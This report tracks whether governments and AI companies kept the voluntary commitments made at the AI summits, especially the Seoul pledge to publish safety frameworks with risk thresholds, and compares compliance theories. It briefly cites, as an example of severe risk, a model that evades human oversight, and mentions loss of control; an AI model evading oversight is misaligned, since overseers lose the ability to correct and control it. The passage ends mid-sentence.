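# Follow-Through on Commitments Made at the AI Summits

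## What governments and companies promised at the four summits

The AI summits are international meetings where heads of government, ministers and technology executives discuss the opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence. Britain hosted the first in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India have each hosted one since. Every summit has produced a joint text by governments, and companies and investors have made their own promises alongside it. In this report, a summit commitment is a voluntary promise made at a summit or announced with one, and a signatory is a government or company that agrees to such a commitment.

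### The meetings and their signatories

Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration there, and New Zealand joined in October 2024, according to the UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration on the first day, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer Ministerial Statement on the second. The Australian Government reproduces both texts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The UK government noted in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that China took part in person, but China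 is not listed as a signatory to either text. Sixteen companies signed a separate pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

France held the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, as co-chair. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists 61 countries and regional blocs as backing the final statement; an early list from the Prime Minister of Canada has 60. The United States and Britain did not sign it. A British spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided harder questions of national security, while the Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment.

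India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in the week of 16 February 2026, and both previous non-signatories signed its declaration. Counts of the signatories differ, probably because some endorsed late. *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (Daily Sabah, 2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations on the day of release. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. *Notes from the AI Governance Center* (Casovan, 2026) put the total at 91.

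### Terms that recur in the promises

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model of 2023 is not one now. Because the Seoul company pledge covers only frontier models, a signatory whose models trail the leaders could argue that the pledge requires very little of it.

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI models. Britain launched one at Bletchley, and Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American one the same week. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* counts the two institutes among the summit's major tangible outcomes.

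A safety framework is a company's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its frontier models. Several companies began publishing these policies in September 2023, before the first summit, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

A threshold in such a policy is the point at which a risk becomes unacceptable unless the company mitigates it. The most concrete kind is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. For example, a model might reach one when it can give real help to someone making a biological weapon. The Seoul text also lets companies define thresholds by estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model.

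### Bletchley: testing and a scientific report

The Bletchley Declaration contains little that anyone could check. The signatories resolved to identify risks of shared concern, build policies suited to them and support a network of scientific research. The only date in it is 2024, when they hoped to meet again, and they did so in Seoul. Two companion documents of 2 November are more specific.

One of the promises concerns testing. Leaders of the EU and ten countries, not including China, met executives from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's record of the session, participants acknowledged that developers and governments should rigorously assess the risks of new models before and after deployment. Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring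 that people outside the company examine models developed in their countries. They planned to invest in the capacity for this testing and to share results where they safely could. Britain set its new institute the first milestone of having an evaluation process ready in time for the next generation of models, including those due for deployment in 2024.

The companies' commitments were less clear than the coverage suggested. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) described a non-binding agreement that the companies had also signed. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* went further and reported that a number of firms had agreed to open their models to the British institute before release. In the chair's record, the companies recognise the importance of collaborating on tests, but no named company agrees to hand over any model by a certain point. Whether companies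 kept the Bletchley promise on pre-deployment testing (testing by outsiders before public release) therefore depends on whether one holds them to the document or to the public account of it. The public account is the stricter standard, and ministers encouraged it. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, for example, said at the close that companies should not be left to mark their own homework.

In the other document, the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), 29 countries and the EU agreed to support an independent review of research on frontier AI, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair and a British secretariat. The review was to summarise existing science without recommending policy, and to appear before the next summit. Few summit commitments are easier to check. An interim version came out in May 2024, in time for Seoul, and the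 full report followed about a week before Paris. Strictly, only the interim version met the original deadline, although the ministers in Seoul had already written the later date for the full report into their statement.

### Seoul: eight points for companies, one ambition for ministers

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the most detailed promise of the series. Nine of the sixteen original signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, Cohere from Canada and Zhipu.ai from China. On 7 February 2025 the British government added names to its official page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, Magic,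 MiniMax and 01.ai, which makes twenty signatories.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the summit in France. For the original sixteen that meant nearly nine months; the four latecomers signed three days before the Paris meeting opened. Twelve of the twenty had published by December 2025, on METR's count. The eight points, as they stand in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), bind a signatory, in the moral sense only, to do the following:

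- **I.** Assess the risks of its frontier models across their whole life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- **II.** Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, monitor how close its models come to them, and explain how it chose them.
- **III.** Describe how it will find and apply measures that keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model).
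- **IV.** Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and go on developing or deploying the model only if the remaining risk stays below it. If no mitigation can achieve that, it will not develop or deploy the model at all.
- **V.** Keep investing in its ability to do all of this.
- **VI.** Adhere to points I to V, with internal roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources for the purpose.
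- **VII.** Be publicly transparent about implementation, except where that would increase risk or disclose commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, and share further detail with trusted actors such as its home government.
- **VIII.** Explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its risks, its framework and its adherence to that framework.

The halt commitment, in the last sentence of point IV, is the strongest promise any company has made at a summit, but it is hard to test from outside. The company sets the threshold under point II and judges for itself whether a model has crossed it. Governments and other trusted actors give input, but none has a veto. Point VIII is weaker still, since a company could satisfy it by explaining that no outsider is involved. Signatories may also change their approach as the science develops if they publish the change and their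 reasons. A preamble lists good practices, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), protection against insider threats and rewards for outsiders who report flaws, but sets no dates for them. Bengio welcomed the pledge, particularly the halt commitment, but told Computer Weekly that regulation would have to accompany it.

In the Ministerial Statement, governments planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which frontier AI risks would become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. The British press release described this as an agreement to develop shared risk thresholds, but the statement commits ministers only to try. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said companies would set the level beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would set the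 level at which a risk counts as severe. The ten countries and the EU that signed the leaders' declaration also said they aimed to build an international network for AI safety science, but they set no date.

### Paris: a joint statement and a great deal of money

The Paris statement is mostly about access, sustainability and work. Its signatories noted the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul without adding to them. The statement's checkable commitments concern a few new bodies: a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on AI and jobs. The signatories also reaffirmed their support for two United Nations projects, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance.

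Most of the promises were made outside the statement. The European Commission counted over 100 concrete actions in *Commission launches new InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment*. Desmarais (2025), in *Here's what has been announced at the AI Action Summit*, and CSIS set out the largest sums: €109 billion for AI in France, €150 billion from a group of companies and investors called the AI Champions, and €50 billion that the Commission added to the AI Champions' money to reach its headline €200 billion. Current AI, a public-interest foundation, began with $400 million from the French government, philanthropists and industry. Some announcements had an aim but no large sum, such as ROOST, a non-profit offering free safety tools for online services, and a coalition for sustainable AI led by France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union.

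### New Delhi: usage data and languages

The New Delhi Declaration commits its signatories to even less. They "take note" of voluntary initiatives, including a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses of AI and a network of scientific institutions. The signatories call the charter a voluntary and non-binding framework. *The Big Picture* (2026), an account of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, overstates the charter's force by describing it as committing nations to expand affordable access. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list, also includes papers on child safety and AI governance.

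The companies' pledge is more definite. On 19 February 2026 a group of firms announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere, all of them Seoul signatories, and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. They promised to publish, by the next summit, anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, so that governments can see how AI is affecting jobs, skills and productivity. They also promised better testing of AI in under-represented languages and cultures. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026), the language work is to involve shared datasets and benchmarks, but each participant can choose its own methods.

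Neither promise concerns severe risk. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, said that people had urgently discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors, but none of this had reached the official outcome (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

### The promises that can be checked

| Promise | Made by | Made to | Due | What would show it |
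|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific report on frontier AI (Bletchley) | 29 countries and the EU; Britain commissions | Policymakers everywhere | Before the next summit | The published report |
| Government testing of new models (Bletchley) | Ten countries, the EU and the AI companies present | Each other and the public | No general date; British institute ready for models of 2024 | Outside tests of named models before release |
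| Safety framework (Seoul) | Sixteen companies, later twenty | The public and home governments | 10 February 2025 | A public document that covers the eight points |
| Halt commitment (Seoul) | The same companies | The public and home governments | Whenever a model's risks cannot be kept below a threshold | A model stopped or withheld, with reasons |
| Proposals on severe-risk thresholds (Seoul) | 27 countries and the EU | Each other | Before the Paris summit | Published proposals |
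| Network for AI safety science (Seoul) | Ten countries and the EU | Each other | None | Regular joint work |
| Public-interest platform and observatories (Paris) | Signatories and founding members | The public | None | Working bodies with staff and output |
| Investment (Paris) | France, the Commission, companies, foundations | France and Europe, mainly | From "coming years" to five years | Money spent and facilities built |
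| Usage data (New Delhi) | Participating AI companies | Policymakers and researchers | The next summit | Published statistics from each company |
| Multilingual evaluation (New Delhi) | The same companies | Users of under-represented languages | None | Published tests, datasets and results |

### No legal force and no permanent body

None of these promises is legally binding. The declarations are political statements, not treaties, and the company pledges are explicitly voluntary. No summit text contains a penalty for a signatory that misses a deadline or withdraws.

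None of the summit documents creates a body to check what happened afterwards. The host changes each time and sets its own agenda, and the documents are kept on the website of the government that issued them. Some of the British pages now carry a notice that they were published under a previous government. The main evidence of follow-through on the Seoul pledge is what companies publish about themselves under point VII. For New Delhi, the Asia Group expects companies to report through existing channels such as the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative, which also relies on self-reporting.

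A permanent inspector looks unlikely soon. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his New Delhi speech, Nolan reported. After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits, in favour of work at the UN and in other existing forums. But in New Delhi Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long argued for regulation, was glad to see any commitments at all and wanted them to lead to binding agreements.

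Switzerland will host the fifth summit at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Swissinfo reported that Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, is the Swiss government's delegate for the summit, and that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. The Geneva summit is the deadline for the usage data that companies promised in New Delhi.

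## What it means to keep a summit commitment

Follow-through has four levels, and each needs its own evidence: whether a company has published a safety framework, whether the framework is strong, whether the company follows it, and whether following it makes anyone safer. A company can meet one level without meeting the next, so the number of Seoul signatories that have published a framework does not show how many kept their commitments.

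### Four levels of follow-through

Delivery means that the promised thing exists. Adequacy means that it is good enough for its purpose. Adherence means that its owner acts on it, and effect means that it changes outcomes. For a safety framework, each level can be met while the next one fails:

| Level | What it means for a safety framework | How the next level can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The company has published the document | The document names no point at which a risk becomes unacceptable |
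| Adequacy | The document sets clear thresholds, tests and safeguards | The company releases a model without running the tests |
| Adherence | The company runs the tests and withholds a dangerous model | A rival releases an equally dangerous model the same month |
| Effect | Less harm occurs than would have occurred without the framework | – |

Mediterranean governments once agreed on a plan against pollution by dropping any meaningful restriction on dumping, according to *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) by the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom. The plan was inadequate, and pollution increased. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, but its members broke it. A Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent, and two American aircraft carriers were nearly 3,000 tons over the limit.

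Keeping a commitment does not guarantee that it will have the intended effect. Chayes and Chayes (1993) note in *On Compliance* that members of the whaling convention fully obeyed its quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

The evidence becomes harder to obtain with each level. Anyone can check whether a document exists, but judging its quality takes expertise, and checking adherence usually takes information from inside the company. Establishing an effect also requires estimating what would have happened without the promise. A scorecard can measure delivery by giving credit for publishing a framework, or adequacy by grading the framework's contents.

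### A clear promise: the International AI Safety Report

The easiest commitment to judge is the review of research that governments commissioned at Bletchley. It was published as the International AI Safety Report, first in an interim version and then in full. A second edition came out before the New Delhi summit, so governments have delivered more than they promised.

Whether the report is adequate depends on its purpose. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, a post by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues for the research organisation GovAI, says the purpose is to give policy discussions a scientific foundation, and calls the interim version the first major international report of its kind on the risks of advanced AI. An independent summary of the research with broad government backing probably meets that need, but it depends on research that scientists have already done,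 and frontier models change between editions. A newer UN panel on AI described this difficulty more broadly in July 2026, saying that policymakers need evidence but may be too late to act by the time it is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

Adherence hardly applies to the report because it recommends no policies for governments to follow. The closest equivalent is for governments to keep supporting the report and use it when they make decisions. Dennis and colleagues wanted countries to renew their support for it in Paris.

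The report's effect is unknown. A minister may cite it in support of a decision already made, and a law may match its findings because both draw on the same studies. Stronger evidence would be official records showing that the report changed a decision, or a finding that appeared in drafts of a law only after the report was published. Comparing similar countries that did and did not use the report would also help, but nearly all the governments that matter most for frontier AI were at Bletchley, so there are few countries to compare them with.

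The UN panel has made it even harder to tell whether the summit report influences policy. The panel's preliminary report also gives governments an assessment of AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the summit report, co-chairs the panel. If a government tightens its rules in 2027 and cites the science, either report could have influenced the decision.

### A vague promise: the G20 on AI

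With a vaguely worded promise, even delivery is difficult to judge. The G20, a forum of major economies separate from the AI summits, made such a promise about AI in 2023, and the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto scored it. The group's method comes from a sister project that has tracked G7 promises since 1996. Raina and Batra (2024), in *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report*, and the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) describe the procedure:

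1. Analysts search the leaders' declaration for commitments. A commitment has to be discrete, precise, politically binding, about the future and collectively agreed. "Pledge" and "agree" normally qualify, but "welcome" and "urge" do not.
2. They select a few that represent the summit as a whole. For 2023 they took nine out of 290.
3. They define the key words in each commitment and write down what will earn each score.
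4. They search public documents and news reports for what each member did between one summit and the next.
5. They give each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failure or for acting against the promise.

The group converts an average score S into a percentage with the formula 50 × (S + 1). A member that partly complies with every commitment therefore gets 50 per cent.

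Much of the New Delhi AI declaration might not pass the first step, since its signatories only "take note" of several voluntary initiatives. Some of the rules for promises that do pass are generous. The lowest form of compliant action is a verbal reference by an official, with budgets, staff, laws and enforcement further up the scale. A government's action does not have to result from the summit, and a government that reaches the goal by chance can still count as compliant. A member that had fulfilled the promise before the summit gets +1 as long as it does not backtrack. One strict rule gives a member −1 if analysts exhaust their sources and find nothing. The AI assessment cites an earlier edition, the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2020), which already had sections on the depth of action and on prior compliance.

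In 2023, G20 leaders promised to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". Members that did both earned +1, and members that only cooperated earned 0. The analysts counted renewing an old effort as promoting, and they accepted verbal affirmation as action. In their *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2024), Raina and Batra gave full marks to 18 of the 20 members and partial marks to Argentina and Mexico. In the final report, all 20 had full marks. The AI promise was the only one of the nine with a perfect score. The average was 85 per cent, and the lowest score was 70 per cent, for closing the gender pay gap.

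Argentina's entry shows how little a member had to do to earn credit. The interim report credited it with cooperation for agreeing to a UN General Assembly resolution on AI. The Assembly had adopted that resolution by consensus, so every other UN member could claim the same credit. Argentina had also hosted a regional conference on AI and helped to organise a seminar on web accessibility. Raina and Batra later raised its score to +1, adding that it had joined a group of countries supporting voluntary AI principles, among other steps. Russia had the worst overall record of any member, and its AI commitment was the only one on which it got full marks.

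The leaders set no target, date or sum of money, so a score of 100 per cent shows only that 20 members took part in talks about AI. That is more the fault of the promise's wording than of the scorers. The same could happen with the Seoul ministers' ambition to develop proposals on severe-risk thresholds. A scorer who accepted speeches and workshops could give every signatory full marks, while one who looked for published proposals might give none.

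The group's scores also don't measure the effects of compliance, which the Global Governance Program treats as a separate matter. The program suggests estimating a summit's potential impact by multiplying each member's compliance score by the size of its economy. But this only gives more weight to compliance by larger economies, and a large country can comply without changing anything.

### Why high compliance may mean little

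Downs and colleagues offered a general explanation for why good compliance records can mislead. They were writing about treaties that limit harmful behaviour such as pollution, tariffs or arms build-ups. Their argument has five premises:

1. Governments choose which agreements to make and what to put in them.
2. They rarely put much effort into negotiating agreements that they expect members to break continually. Existing agreements are therefore a skewed sample, in which easy promises are over-represented.
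3. Agreements differ in depth, meaning how far they make members depart from what they would have done anyway. A shallow agreement gives members little reason to cheat.
4. In many areas each side gains from mutual restraint but would gain more by cheating while the others hold back. There, the temptation to cheat grows with depth, so a deeper agreement needs heavier punishment to hold it together.
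5. Most agreements that work without much enforcement are shallow.

A high rate of compliance under weak enforcement is little evidence that governments would keep a demanding promise under the same conditions. Downs and colleagues compare assuming that they would to the mistake of a school board member who attends concerts after her district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 per cent. She hears no more wrong notes than in a district that made no cuts and concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

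The fourth premise rests on a mathematical model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 per cent. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5 per cent, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, but with an interest rate of 5 per cent per period, even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 per cent.

The fifth premise is the most open to dispute, but some evidence supports it. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels, and the next allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them. Downs and colleagues concede that later arms treaties made deep cuts without enforcement provisions, but point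 out that the Soviet system was collapsing at the time. Measurement is also a problem, because nobody can observe what a government would have done without an agreement. Downs and colleagues suggest using the situation at signing or the earlier trend, and admit that both are crude.

### Why a broken promise may not be cheating

Downs and colleagues wrote their article in reply to what they called the managerial school, which included the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. Three years earlier, Chayes and Chayes had argued that nobody can measure how well states comply with treaties in general, so scholars have to start from an assumption. They assumed that states tend to comply, because officials save effort by following an established rule instead of weighing its advantages and disadvantages again, governments negotiate treaties that suit their interests, and states feel bound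 by the law.

If that is right, most failures have a cause other than a decision to cheat. One cause is ambiguity, since negotiators often cover up a disagreement with wording that each side can read in its own way. Another is a lack of capacity. Four years after the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully met their duty to report their consumption of the chemicals it covers, and most of the rest were developing countries without the necessary expertise. A government may also need years to change an industry, and a check made too early will make it look like a violator.

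Chayes and Chayes therefore had little faith in sanctions, which are costly, hard to organise and may not work. They preferred to manage noncompliance by clarifying what an agreement requires, helping members that lack the capacity to comply and making everyone's conduct visible. They also thought that an agreement can survive some violations, much as American police tolerate drivers who go about ten miles an hour over the limit.

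Their article also answers the charge of shallowness. A weak agreement can be the first step towards a strong one. The ozone convention of 1985 required little more than cooperation on research and policy. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required a 50 per cent cut by 2000, and in 1990 its members agreed to a complete phase-out.

Both sides can cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but they discharged between three and thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to install separate ballast tanks, and almost every owner complied. The managerial school regarded this as a success for transparency, because an inspector can see a tank far more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues replied that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which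 cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Since the visible rule and the penalty were introduced together, it is impossible to tell from this case which one made owners comply.

### What each view predicts for AI pledges

If Downs and colleagues are right, signatories will keep the promises that demand little of them and break or soften the demanding ones. Publishing a safety framework demanded little of the companies that had already begun to do so in 2023, and more of the rest. The halt commitment is potentially the most demanding, because a company that stops work on a model could lose its lead to a rival. Open breaches may still be rare, since each company sets its own threshold and can choose a lenient one at the start or change it later.

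Chayes and Chayes would expect failures mainly where the wording is vague, such as the duty to assess risks during training "as appropriate", and among signatories short of specialists or time, such as the four latecomers to the Seoul pledge. Late publication followed by steady improvement would fit this view well. The remedy would be meetings like the one the British institute and GovAI held in November 2024, where, according to Dennis and colleagues, companies shared detailed updates on their frameworks.

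Neither theory fits AI pledges neatly. The pledges are not law, which removes one of the reasons Chayes and Chayes gave for expecting compliance. The summits also have not followed the path of the ozone agreements so far, since the Paris and New Delhi declarations added nothing to the Seoul promises on severe risk. Punishment, meanwhile, is more practical for companies than for states, because a government can fine a company under domestic law.

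The useful evidence is therefore which companies break their commitments, and which commitments they break. Downs and colleagues have the better explanation if large, well-staffed companies break clearly worded promises when keeping them would be expensive, while Chayes and Chayes have the better one if small companies fall behind and then catch up with help. If no company broke a halt commitment, that would favour neither explanation, because it could mean that no model had become too dangerous or that companies had set their thresholds too high for any model to reach.

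## Publishing safety frameworks and defining risk thresholds

Twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments had published a safety framework by December 2025, and the evidence from 2026 does not show that any others have done so since. Most of the twelve frameworks set risk thresholds, but an outsider could rarely tell when a model had crossed one. Governments hoped to propose shared thresholds in time for the Paris summit, but neither the Paris nor the New Delhi declaration contains any.

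### The count at three dates

The companies had until the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks, and some published that week. The count closest to the deadline is from March, when METR listed twelve companies with a policy and marked xAI's as a draft. So at most eleven signatories had a finished framework on time.

In December 2025 the number of companies that had published a framework was still twelve, and *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave the same figure. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's running list of the frameworks, named six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung had each published something other than a framework.

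The best evidence from 2026 covers only seven signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, uses evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. At that point, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had public frameworks, but Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) did not. Twelve is therefore still the best figure for December 2026, though it will be too low if any of the other six companies without a framework has published one since METR's list.

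| Signatory | Position in December 2025 | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Framework published | Now at version 3.4 |
| Meta | Framework published | New version on 8 April 2026 |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI | Framework published | Still public in June 2026 |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia | Framework published | December 2025 |
| Mistral AI, Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Still none in June 2026 |
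| 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute | None | December 2025 |
| IBM | Summary of existing practices | December 2025 |
| Samsung | Framework for on-device AI | December 2025 |

Publication rates differ much more by country than by when signatories joined. Nine of the eleven American signatories have published a safety framework, but none of the three Chinese signatories had done so when last listed. Ten of the sixteen original signatories have published one, as have two of the four that joined three days before the deadline.

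xAI, which finished its draft, was the only missing company to catch up during 2025. If the companies had only needed more time, as Chayes and Chayes would expect, others should have caught up too. A lack of staff cannot explain every case either, because IBM and Samsung are among the largest companies on the list.

### Documents that only partly fit the promise

Whether a few of the signatories have delivered depends on how strictly one reads the promise of a framework "focused on severe risks".

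xAI had a public document in time for the summit, but a company can drop a draft without breaking its word. The finished version that the Future of Life Institute cites carries the date 20 August 2025, more than six months after the deadline. The fairest description is that xAI kept the promise late.

IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices. It is hard to count this as fulfilling the pledge, which required companies to say at what point a severe risk would become intolerable and what they would do about it. If IBM believes its models are too far behind the leading ones to pose such risks, it could have published a short framework explaining this and listing the test results that would change its assessment.

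Samsung's framework covers on-device AI, meaning models small enough to run on a phone or household appliance. These are not frontier models, so the pledge doesn't apply to them. Samsung must still publish a framework for any frontier models it is developing. If it has none, the pledge it signed requires almost nothing of it.

By the same standard, Cohere's place among the twelve would be in doubt. METR counts Cohere's framework but notes that it does not focus solely on catastrophic risk, and says it covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. At Seoul, the UK government gave different examples of severe risk: a model that helps someone acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, or one that evades human oversight. Removing Cohere would lower the count to eleven, while keeping it and adding IBM and Samsung would raise it to fourteen.

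Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers of the most advanced models adopt a safety framework and answer to regulators for it. Mistral may therefore have to write a framework that the public never sees. This would not fulfil its Seoul promise to publish one, but it might do more for safety than a weak public document, since a regulator can ask questions and demand changes. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics", so the company may not think a framework is worth writing. Meta, by contrast, declined to sign the Code but has published a framework.

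### Z.ai and the argument that its models are not ready

In a survey that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published in July, Z.ai said it had an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) under control. It said it preferred not to release the plan because its models had not reached that level.

That is a poor reason for not publishing a safety framework. Thresholds are meant to commit a company to a response before it has a dangerous model and a commercial reason to release it. Z.ai's models have also become much more capable since then. GLM-5.3, from August 2026, scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming vulnerabilities in source code. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that this was the highest score of any model in Z.ai's own tests.

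Z.ai responded with some caution, launching the model as a paid service but holding back the weights for about two weeks so that selected security partners could evaluate it. This was the right moment to pause, because once a company releases weights, anyone can run the model and the company cannot recall it. But Z.ai had not published a threshold, so nobody outside the company could know what result would have led it to keep the weights private permanently.

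Chinese developers generally publish little about safety when they release a model. According to *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 releases by nine of these developers, including Z.ai and MiniMax, between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found public safety test results at launch for nine releases, or 1.1 per cent. Only three documents covered a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological threats, and GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of this kind. The developers may have run other tests in private, but there is very little public evidence for judging Z.ai or MiniMax by their results instead of their policies.

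### What the twelve frameworks contain

In December 2025 METR compared the twelve frameworks on nine elements. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine contain capability thresholds, and nine state when the company will test its models. Seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities in those tests. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

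METR names the companies behind each figure, so it is possible to see how the elements combine:

| Company | Capability thresholds | Halts deployment | Halts development | Elements, out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 8 |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 7 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 6 |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 5 |
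| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | 5 |
| Cohere | No | No | No | 4 |

The Seoul halt commitment covers both development and deployment, but only six of the twenty signatories had published conditions for halting both by December 2025. That is half the number of frameworks usually counted. The pattern is close to what Downs and colleagues would predict. Every company included the elements it would find least burdensome, such as a process for changing its own policy, and the gaps are mostly in the elements that could delay a product.

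A "yes" in the table does not mean that the company would really stop, because METR recorded whether an element was present, however weak the wording. The table may also understate compliance, because the Seoul text allows thresholds based on something other than capability. Naver, Nvidia and Cohere have therefore not necessarily broken the promise to set thresholds. However, the UK government announced that companies would release their thresholds before the Paris summit.

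The comparison also reflects the frameworks at one point in time, and companies revise them often. METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 or later, and the comparison used an earlier one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a general weakening of key safety commitments at the largest companies. Other changes have broadened the frameworks. Meta's first framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced a replacement that adds loss of control.

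### Three thresholds for biological risk

Biological risk is the easiest area in which to compare thresholds, because every framework except Cohere's covers it in some form. The versions from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, as METR quoted them in December 2025, are built very differently:

| Company | Whom the model helps | Compared with | The model crosses the threshold if |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | A novice with a basic technical background | Tools available in 2021 | It gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables the novice to create a known biological or chemical threat |
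| Google DeepMind ("uplift level 1") | People with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | Its help adds "expected harm at severe scale" |
| xAI | Anyone who asks | Nothing | It answers at least 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry |

Researchers can partly measure whether a model meets OpenAI's threshold. In an uplift trial, they give one group of novices the model and another group only older tools, then compare their performance on relevant tasks. But they cannot let anyone make a real weapon, so they use harmless substitutes or written plans, and somebody must decide how large a difference is "meaningful". OpenAI once described its deep research model, before safeguards, as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. An outsider with the same results could reasonably have concluded that the model had already crossed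 the threshold.

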